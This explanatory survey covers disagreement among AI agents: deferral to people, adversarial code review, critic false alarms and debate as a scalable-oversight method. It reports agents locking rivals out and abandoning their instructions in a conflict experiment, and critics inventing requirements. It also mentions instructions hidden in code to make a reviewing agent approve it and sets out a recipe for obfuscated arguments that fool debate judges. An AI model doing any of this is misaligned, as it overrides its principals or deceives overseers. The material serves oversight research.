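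After the last round, the agents were unanimous and wrong on 586 of 4,158 questions. The conformal rule left more than one option on 81.9% of these, and so would have referred them to a person. It would also have referred 31.9% of the questions on which the agents were unanimous and right. A much simpler rule, which refers a question whenever the highest average probability is below 0.95, would have referred 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal rule's advantages are therefore its guarantee and its shortlist. But the shortlist can be long, and in law it contained almost seven of the ten options on average.

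In law, debate made the agents so sure of some wrong answers that the rule had to keep options they had nearly dismissed. An option needed an average probability of 2.0% to stay on the shortlist before the agents had read one another's answers, but only 0.3% after the last round.

### Why the first votes are a better guide

A simpler way to decide what to refer is to count how many agents agree, but the count becomes less useful once the agents have consulted each other. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested this on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three agents with specialist roles each analysed a question and voted. They then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again.

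The researchers used a score called AUROC to measure how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen question the team got wrong than on one it got right, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 out of 100 is no better than guessing. Across three models and both sets of questions, the score was 62 to 69 for the first votes and 54 to 57 for the second.

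Agreement was a less reliable sign of a right answer after the agents consulted each other. When they ended up unanimous on an English question, their answer was right 81% to 94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one. Lone dissenters switched to the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of cases when they were right and 63% to 78% when they were wrong. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters switched, agreement remained about as informative as it had been before consultation.

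With Qwen3-32B on the English questions, 16.7% of the final answers were wrong. If the team referred the 20% of questions with the least agreement to people, 15.5% of the remaining answers would be wrong if it measured agreement by the second votes, and 10.2% if it used the first votes.

Recording the first votes requires no extra model calls. Skipping the consultation when those votes were unanimous kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and reduced the number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7 on average. The study used only exam questions and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so a hospital would have to repeat the measurement on its own cases. Conformal social choice can still flag many errors after a debate, perhaps because the agents' probabilities still reflect some of the doubt that their votes no longer show.

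### Disagreements about values

When agents represent different values, a person may want to know what conclusions those values lead to, and early agreement can hide this. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy discussions on child welfare and housing. Three agents argued for three options. Seven others, each instructed to favour a value such as security, simplicity or risk-taking, ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

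When all seven agents ran on the same model, they often chose the same option regardless of their assigned values. Running each agent on a different small model reduced a measure of clustering among their first choices from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing.

Some of this variety came from the models rather than the values. Three agents were all told to favour security, yet they behaved differently, and one often argued about performance instead. To correct for this, Sela had a stronger model score how faithfully each agent had reasoned from its assigned value, and weighted the votes by that score. Clustering fell further on child welfare, to 40.8%. On housing it rose slightly, to 26.6%, because the agents that reasoned most faithfully happened to prefer the same option. A system that reports value conflicts should probably show each ranking with its reasons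 and leave the weighting to the reader.

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, the content moderation study that compares agents' reasoning as well as their decisions, suggests what to do with each pattern. The researchers checked the patterns on 600 posts that people had also rated, using a scale of human disagreement from 0 to 1:

| Agents' reasoning | Agents' decisions | Suggested action | Posts | Human disagreement |
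|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different reasons | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | Decide | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Refer to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

The suggested actions are defaults. Whatever the default, the system refers a post to a person if the law requires it or the risk of harm is high. It may decide on a low-risk post itself if a referral would be expensive.

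People disagreed more about the posts that divided the agents. But the two kinds of split differ by only 0.031, which is weak support for treating them differently. People disagreed almost as much about the 24 posts on which the agents agreed for similar reasons as about the posts that divided the agents, yet the system would decide those 24 without recording different reasons. All five agents ran on the same model, so their agreement may reflect a shared blind spot.

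The four patterns scored an F1 of 0.548 at finding the posts that people disagreed about most, compared with 0.503 for the difference in reasoning alone. F1 here combines the share of flagged posts that were contested (40.1%) with the share of contested posts that the system flagged (84.5%). About three in five flagged posts were not among the most contested but would still have taken up a reviewer's time.

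### Incompatible instructions

Agents can also be at odds because people have given them tasks that cannot all succeed. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Truce:** all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
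- **Force:** an agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Not settled:** the conflict continued until time ran out.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them an agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

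In many of the truces, the agents asked for a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead compared their versions for speed, and the agents with slower versions abandoned their instructions. That ended the conflict peacefully, but speed may not have been what the people who gave the instructions cared about. Agents that discover incompatible instructions should stop and ask whoever has authority over all of them.

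### What referral costs

A person takes time to answer, and the app stays broken in the meantime. Suppose the team's answer is right with probability $p$, a person's answer is right with probability $h$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and a referral costs $c$ in delay and working time. Referral is then worthwhile if

$$(h-p)L > c$$

If the team is right 80% of the time, the person is right 95% of the time and a mistake costs $10,000, a referral is worth up to $1,500. If the mistake costs $100 to undo, the referral is worth up to $15. Teams rarely know these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are often enough to distinguish a reversible edit from a deletion of customer data.

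Too many referrals can overwhelm the people who receive them. About 70% of the unanimous answers that conformal social choice would have flagged after the last round were correct. A reviewer who keeps finding correct answers may start approving them without looking. A team can reduce the load by tolerating more misses. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.10 cut referrals from 65.8% to 27.6% in health, but only from 93.8% to 79.1% in law. A team can also refer only the disagreements that affect a decision. If two agents dispute a revenue figure that no conclusion depends on, the team can note the dispute in the record instead of referring it.

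Listing rival positions side by side can also make a weak theory look as credible as a strong one. A record should show how much independent evidence each position has and which tests it has failed. In the debugging example, the record lists Agent C's theory under the tests tried rather than among the unresolved positions. If someone later finds that the setting never took effect and the app was still saving messages, the record shows which test to repeat.

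## Adversarial review: agents assigned to find faults

A team can also create disagreement on purpose by assigning one agent, the critic, to find faults in another's work. Without a critic, the agents may all accept a piece of work only because none of them looked hard for mistakes.

Suppose Agent A has repaired the app that exits after one message by making the message loop repeat. A review might go like this:

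1. Agent A, the author, submits the new code along with the original bug report.
2. A critic with a fresh context, which has not seen how Agent A arrived at the repair, lists the faults it finds. It reports that the loop keeps running after the user quits, and that the app keeps no log of messages.
3. Agent A answers each point. It replies that quitting does end the loop, and that nobody asked for a log.
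4. An arbiter that neither wrote nor criticized the code rules on each point, unless a program can settle it. Here, an agent can run the app, quit and see whether the process is still active. The arbiter drops the complaint about the log, because the bug report doesn't mention one.
5. Agent A fixes whatever faults remain.

The arbiter needs the option of not deciding. In VeriHarness, Zhang and colleagues' system for checking office work, the model that rules on the other copies' findings also starts with a fresh context. It can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved.

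An agent's own reasoning may lead it to defend its work, which is the reason for giving a reviewer a fresh context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of reported faults that were real with the share of planted errors found. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, reliably worse than the fresh one. An earlier version of the paper also reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over a single self-review, but it disappeared once Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified. A fresh critic needs only one extra session, so it is a reasonable default, but this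 study is weak evidence for it.

### Told to oppose, or told to report what matters

Some critics are told to report only faults that would change whether the team accepts the work. Others are told to oppose the work whatever its quality. OpenAI's code reviewer can report only the most serious and certain problems, as many as possible, or something in between. Reporting more problems catches more real bugs but raises more false alarms.

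Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of reporting a possible fault:

$$P \cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-P) \cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the fault is real, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the time saved by catching it, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the time needed to check the report, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the additional time lost if the report is wrong. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour of later work, checking takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The report is worth making if $60P - 10 - 5(1-P) > 0$, or when $P$ is above 23%. If catching the fault would save only 5 minutes, it isn't worth reporting even when the critic is certain.

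A critic that must oppose everything will object even to good work, so only the content of its objections can be evidence of a fault. This is a known weakness of the devil's advocate, a person or agent assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research showing that people in this role often struggle to argue for what they don't believe and raise superficial objections.

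Models vary in how well they keep to the role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents, one with an adversarial persona, voted on constitutional provisions. The adversarial agent voted against 94% of the provisions when it ran on one company's model and against none when it ran on another's. Keeping to the role too faithfully is also a problem. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned agents to defend or attack political statements. The attacker largely stayed critical even when the facts supported the statement, whereas a single contrary fact could make the defender abandon its role.

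An agent that really disagrees reached a different conclusion before anyone assigned it a side. Agent B would be a useful critic of Agent A's repair because it has a network log that the repair doesn't explain. It may be too attached to its own theory, but it can point to evidence for its objection. A team can find such an agent only by collecting independent answers first.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

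Suppose critics report 100 bugs, of which 30 are real. A reviewer checks the reports and passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 27 real bugs and 14 false reports, so 66% of the surviving reports are real. In general, if a share $p$ of the reports is real, and the reviewer passes a share $s$ of the real ones and $f$ of the false ones, the share that is real afterwards is

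$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

A second reviewer with the same pass rates helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes:

| | Real bugs left | False reports left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One reviewer | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Second reviewer, independent | 24.3 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Second reviewer, copies half of the first one's verdicts | 25.7 | 8.4 | 75% |
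| Second reviewer, copies all of them | 27 | 14 | 66% |

Two independent reviewers also throw away about 6 of the 30 real bugs, and nobody will notice unless the bugs turn up later.

The share of reports that are real after review depends heavily on the share that were real before it. The software project curl closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share it could confirm below 5% (Agarwal, 2026, *Refute-or-Promote*). If 5 reports in 100 are real, only 19% of those the same reviewer keeps will be real, and adding a second independent reviewer raises this to 52%.

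### How often critics of code are wrong

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error by having 12 models review code that describes computer chips. Each of the 114 designs had a correct module and a buggy one, and most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. The reviewer saw one module at a time with its specification and could not run the code. Altogether, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

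The last column of the table gives the results of the formula above for a project where one module in ten is buggy. This is probably closer to ordinary work than the test, where half the modules were buggy.

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Share of rejections that would be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 46% |
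| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |

GPT-4.1 misses fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but a developer who followed its advice would spend most of their time on code that works. The reviewer wrongly rejected many modules for breaking requirements it had invented, for instance about timing or coding style, and others because it misapplied the rules of the language.

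The weaker reviewers did better with a simple change in order, giving their reasoning before their verdict. By default, they had to give the verdict first. When Mahmud had them trace the logic step by step and give their reason before the verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Tracing the logic after the verdict didn't help. In 15 cases, a model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module and then explained why it was buggy.

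Asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because the five verdicts were identical for more than 93% of the modules. A majority vote among three models from different companies did no better than the best single model. Tests that use artificial bugs may also overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. On 42 designs where both kinds were available, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

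A critic can also reject buggy code for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's test, 94% of the correct rejections named the actual defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. An arbiter should therefore check whether the stated fault is real rather than rely on the critic's verdict.

Reviewers in commercial use have better tools. OpenAI found that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run programs caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that search for bugs in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. The system then checks their findings against how the code behaves. After Anthropic adopted it, the share of the company's code changes that received substantive comments rose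 from 16% to 54%. Its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

OpenAI's 2024 critic models are an early version of adversarial review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted bugs in code and rated each critique on whether it caught them and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks. Long critiques tended to score well for coverage, so the researchers had to measure false alarms separately. Trębacz and colleagues write that those critics handled simpler tasks and weren't suitable for deployment.

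A critic that runs on the same model as the author may miss the same faults. OpenAI uses the same model to write code and to review it. Programmers changed the code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by AI, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar. The rates aren't enough to tell whether the reviewer misses the same faults as the AI author, because people may ignore a correct comment about something trivial, and the two kinds of code may contain different faults.

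Authors may also try to influence the critic. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents will replace human reviewers, warns that someone could hide an instruction in the code telling the reviewing agent to approve it.

### Trying to refute a bug report

Agarwal's system applies criticism to the bug reports themselves. It assumes that most reports from AI agents are wrong and makes each one survive several attempts to disprove it:

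1. Several agents search different parts of a program. For each possible bug, the agent that found it must also explain why it might be harmless.
2. One agent argues that the bug is real, and two others try to refute it. The two see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning cannot sway them.
3. If the report survives, two agents argue for it and three against. Some have the full history and others start fresh.
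4. An agent tries to trigger the bug in the running program.
5. A model from a different company criticizes what is left.

In a month of work on security libraries and other software, this process rejected about 135 of 171 reports. The campaign found four vulnerabilities that received official identifiers and produced several accepted fixes. The high rejection rate doesn't establish that the process was accurate, because Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected reports described real bugs.

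In at least one case, the agents unanimously dismissed a real fault in the colour-management library lcms2, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, then found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough, and the fault received an official identifier.

Unanimous agreement also misled the team during an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, when ten reviewers all confirmed a serious flaw that did not exist. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about secret messages from differences in the program's responses. An agent with a fresh context compiled the program and ran three test cases, and the responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical. All the reviewers had relied on the same false assumption. After this, Agarwal made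 step 4 compulsory. But tests can mislead too. In another project, a test that seemed to confirm a leak had instead detected its own calculation.

The model from a different company rejected only about five reports that had survived the earlier stages, but in one project it found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that reviewers from the author's model family had approved. Agarwal did not test the system with individual steps removed, so each step's contribution is unknown. The procedure also changed during the campaign, and a single expert chose the targets and overruled some of the agents' decisions.

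### Anthropic's vulnerability search

A larger experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, combined peer review with a separate arbiter. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and the arbiter decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in an assigned part of the code.

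| Claude Mythos Preview | Vulnerabilities | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 45 cooperating agents | 266 | 27 million |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million |

The cooperating agents found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about 4 times as many tokens. But the independent agents had instructions to look in the core code, and roughly half of the cooperating agents' findings were outside it. Anthropic judged that the two methods found a comparable number of vulnerabilities per token within the core code. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so running both methods would find more than either alone.

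This does not show how much peer review helped, because the cooperating agents could also choose where to search, build their own tools and specialize in certain kinds of vulnerability, and they ran for longer. To isolate the effect of review, Anthropic would have to run the same team with the forum and the arbiter but without peer review, then compare the numbers of valid and false findings it submitted. Review mainly removes false reports, so it might have saved the arbiter a lot of work without changing the total of 266.

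### Proofs and diagnoses

In mathematics, a critic can look for a faulty step without being able to solve the problem. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had three older models work on competition problems under several plans for dividing the discussion. Each plan produced an answer with a short written argument. A judge then looked for specific errors in every argument, without solving the problem itself, and picked the best-supported answer.

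On five sets of maths and physics problems, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for their best member and 58.7% for that member with a computing budget similar to the team's. In one case, all three models initially gave wrong answers. One had the right central idea but miscounted, another corrected the count, and the third checked the corrected argument.

Criticism seems to help most when agents can recognize correct reasoning. Across eight sets of questions, the team improved more on its best member when correct reasoning was easier to recognize (a rank correlation of 0.90). On questions of knowledge and logic, a second team produced at least one right answer 87.9% of the time but chose a right answer only 72.8% of the time. Pappu and colleagues scored final answers rather than complete proofs, and the plans differed in much more than who criticized whom. If an agent writes its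 proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

Medical diagnosis has no such checker, and ordering another test costs money. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. One of them, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out. The others track the possible diagnoses, choose tests, limit costs and check for consistency.

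*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult published cases. OpenAI's o3 model was right 78.6% of the time on its own and ordered $7,850 of tests per case. With the five roles, it was right 81.9% of the time and ordered $4,735 of tests per case. The saving was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not.

We cannot determine Dr. Challenger's contribution from these figures, because Nori and colleagues did not report results for a version without it. After reading some of the cases, they credited Dr. Challenger and the doctor who tracks the diagnoses with making the panel look for contrary evidence. In their main example, the panel asked a patient about drinking hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795, while o3 alone spent $3,431 and got it wrong. But it was the doctor who tracks the diagnoses,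 not Dr. Challenger, who had raised that possibility. The test also included no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

A study of the system appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It scored 83% on complex cases and 80% on a set of emergency cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). These scores are for the whole panel, and the cases were simulated.

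### Juries that examine an agent's behaviour

Adversarial review can also test how an agent behaves under pressure. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system that puts an agent through a conversation full of traps, such as a fake company policy or a request, disguised as fiction, for private data. Several jurors with different personas then score the transcript separately. If they disagree, they vote again. Each judgement has to cite the turn that supports it, so a developer can check it.

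In trials of agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and programming, strong agents usually failed only on particular measures or at particular moments, so an overall score would have hidden these failures. A small local model running the system could still challenge agents built on much larger models, but Bousetouane advises checking its judgements in subtle cases against a stronger model's.

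Jurors may simply converge when they vote again, as Shu's judges did, so a developer should keep their first scores.

### Endless objections and the cost of review

A critic can nearly always think of something else to say. In Song's *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work as before, in some cases twice. In one version of the second review, the critic first asked questions, and a separate session answered them on the author's behalf.

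| Average per piece (five planted errors) | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second review after questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

After the author answered questions, the second review raised about nine new false alarms for every planted error it found that the first had missed. For half of the pieces, it found no new planted errors. The critic also began criticizing the author's answers instead of the work, and telling it not to helped only a little.

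Song may have overcounted false alarms, since any real fault that had not been planted would count as one. The experiment also asked the critic to find new errors in the second round. A team could instead give the critic the author's replies and ask it only to uphold or withdraw its existing objections. Song did not test this approach, but it would put less pressure on the critic to invent errors.

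Real software reviews need several rounds because the code changes in between. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,269 tasks from such reviews and found that performance fell in later rounds. The models forgot earlier faults and confused resolved problems with new ones. In their reference answers, Zheng and colleagues marked each fault as new, open, resolved or reopened. A similar list would give the critic less to remember.

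Stopping early risks missing serious problems. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) distinguishes unsupported objections, such as accusing a paper of mixing test data into its training data when the paper documents a clean split, from serious omissions, such as not noticing that a paper lacks a fair comparison. Cutting objections reduces unsupported ones but can leave more omissions. The system this study describes checks existing objections against the evidence and searches separately for what the review has missed. It does not treat a review as finished while a question with serious consequences is unresolved.

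Each extra critic and round takes more money and time. Agarwal's month-long campaign cost about $250 on an ordinary subscription, not counting the researcher's labour. Anthropic's code review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes per change on average, and InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this would be practical for teams that make many changes. At 200 changes a day, the bill would be $3,000 to $5,000. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes and gives trivial ones a lighter check, but small changes can also be risky. In one of the company's examples, a one-line change that looked routine would have stopped users from logging in.

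## Debate as a method of AI oversight: the theory

The arbiter in an adversarial review must be able to tell whether an objection is right. If an AI system writes a 400-page contract, or a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, a person may be unable to judge the work, a critic's objection to it or the author's reply. Supervising AI systems on tasks like these is known as scalable oversight, and oversight debate is one proposed method.

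### The debate game

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed trains two debaters, whom researchers usually call Alice and Bob, in five steps:

1. Alice and Bob see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

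The rules do not force either debater to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues hope that training will eventually lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because either would lose by lying. That will happen only if a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

One reason to expect this is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out. In one of the researchers' examples, Alice and Bob can see a photo of a cat but the judge can't, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. Alice says the photo shows a cat and marks a small rectangle with the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob says it shows a dog and has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until he and Alice disagree about one pixel and she reveals it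 to the judge.

Making debaters commit to an answer helps the honest one win. In a small test with images of digits, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar.

Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. The full case for an answer may be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but an opponent needs to refute only one statement in it to win. This rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters then have to state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the first debater has overstated its strength.

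A debater may also argue that nobody can answer the question within the limits of the debate. The judge should reward that claim only if the debater defends it successfully. Otherwise, claiming ignorance would always be the safe choice.

### Narrowing a long calculation to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a judge can settle a dispute about a calculation too long to repeat. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous claim, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one.

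| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32: 11 primes; 33–64: 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48: 4; 49–64: 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–56: 1; 57–64: 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–60: 2; 61–64: 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 5 | 57–58: 1; 59–60: 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57: prime; 58: not prime | Neither is prime | 57 |

The judge checks one number, finds that 57 = 3 × 19, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had told the truth, every range Bob could dispute would have led to a true claim about a single number, and Alice would have won.

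Each round halves the range, so about 40 rounds are enough for a trillion numbers. The judge only has to do one addition per round and one check at the end.

The same method works for other long calculations. Alice states the result after half of the steps and after all of them, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The calculation must give the same result every time, because otherwise two honest debaters could get different results.

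### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out which questions debate could answer in principle. They replaced the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists often use polynomial time as a rough definition of practical computation.

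| What the judge hears about question $q$ | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $H(q)$ | P |
| One statement from Alice | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A debate whose length can grow with the question | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

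The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". The third row therefore means that Alice can make a statement $x$ that convinces the judge, whatever reply $y$ Bob gives.

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. A large Sudoku may be hard to solve, for example, but anyone can check a completed one. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. A novice can't tell from the opening move, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score.

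For any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can provably get the right answer from a debate of polynomial length if both sides play optimally. With a single adviser, the same kind of judge can solve only problems in NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Optimal play means that each debater always finds the best statement, however much computation that takes. In the prime game, Bob would have to know the right count for every range. No real system can do this for all PSPACE problems, and Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy. They take it as a sign that the judge's limits need not restrict a trained system.

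### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Bob knows from a reliable source that there are 18 primes up to 64 but can't count the primes in any smaller range. He is right that Alice's total is wrong, but each time the range is halved, he has to guess which half contains the error. The probability of guessing correctly six times in a row is 1 in 64. For a range up to a trillion, the probability of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in a trillion.

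Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters can often create this situation on purpose. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a trick. Some debaters, for instance, made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly.

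They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a few false steps that neither debater can locate, even though both know that the conclusion is wrong. The recipe is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
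3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support a false answer. The debater doesn't need to know which premises are false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater shows that the number is not prime, using a fast test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent would need to be able to factor the number to reliably tell which one. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains a mistake somewhere.

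A judge might not be fooled in this example, because people can check the proof far more easily than they can factor the number. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In each case the judge saw a long argument that one debater said was probably sound and the other said probably had a flaw somewhere. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

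Rejecting all long arguments would not solve the problem, because many honest ones are long too. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of experience with similar cases, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify, which is a far smaller set than the PSPACE result seemed to imply.

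### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the work an honest debater has to do. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

They model a task as written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. Drafting a contract is an example, since whether a clause is ambiguous depends on how people read it. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge asks an actual person. In the simplest version, the debate goes like this:

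1. Alice follows the instructions and states the result.
2. Bob follows them too and disputes the result if it is wrong.
3. They narrow the dispute to one step, much as in the prime game.
4. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

For a task that takes $T$ steps and $S$ memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, each debater needs $T \log T$ steps and the judge needs $S \log T$ steps. The number of human judgements is constant, so a person would have to assess no more sentences in a 1,000-page contract than in a ten-page one.

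If human judgements never vary, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 version, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps. The researchers also give a proof for judgements that vary from person to person or from day to day, assuming that slight changes in how people tend to answer individual questions can't change the final result much. In this case, the honest debater wins more often than not, and taking the majority verdict of several debates is more reliable. The researchers checked the main theorem for this case in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

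The people are needed only during training. When someone later uses the system, Bob still reviews Alice's output, and the system accepts it unless Bob points out a flaw.

The protocol assumes that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that people could judge, given enough time, and that they can predict those judgements. It also treats the human answers as correct by definition.

Obfuscation is not a problem here because Bob can work through the whole task and find the step that went wrong. The proof also covers tasks where Alice must devise and justify a solution, as long as the justification is short enough to check in full with a polynomial number of human judgements. This condition is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano described. The guarantee does not apply to arguments so long that Bob can examine only parts of them.

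### Prover-estimator debate

The next proposal is for such longer arguments. In recursive debate, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, then breaks one of these into smaller ones, and so on, so that most of the argument never appears in full. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, change what Bob has to do in a debate of this kind. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim:

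1. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice disputes an estimate by arguing that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues in the same way on that subclaim, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

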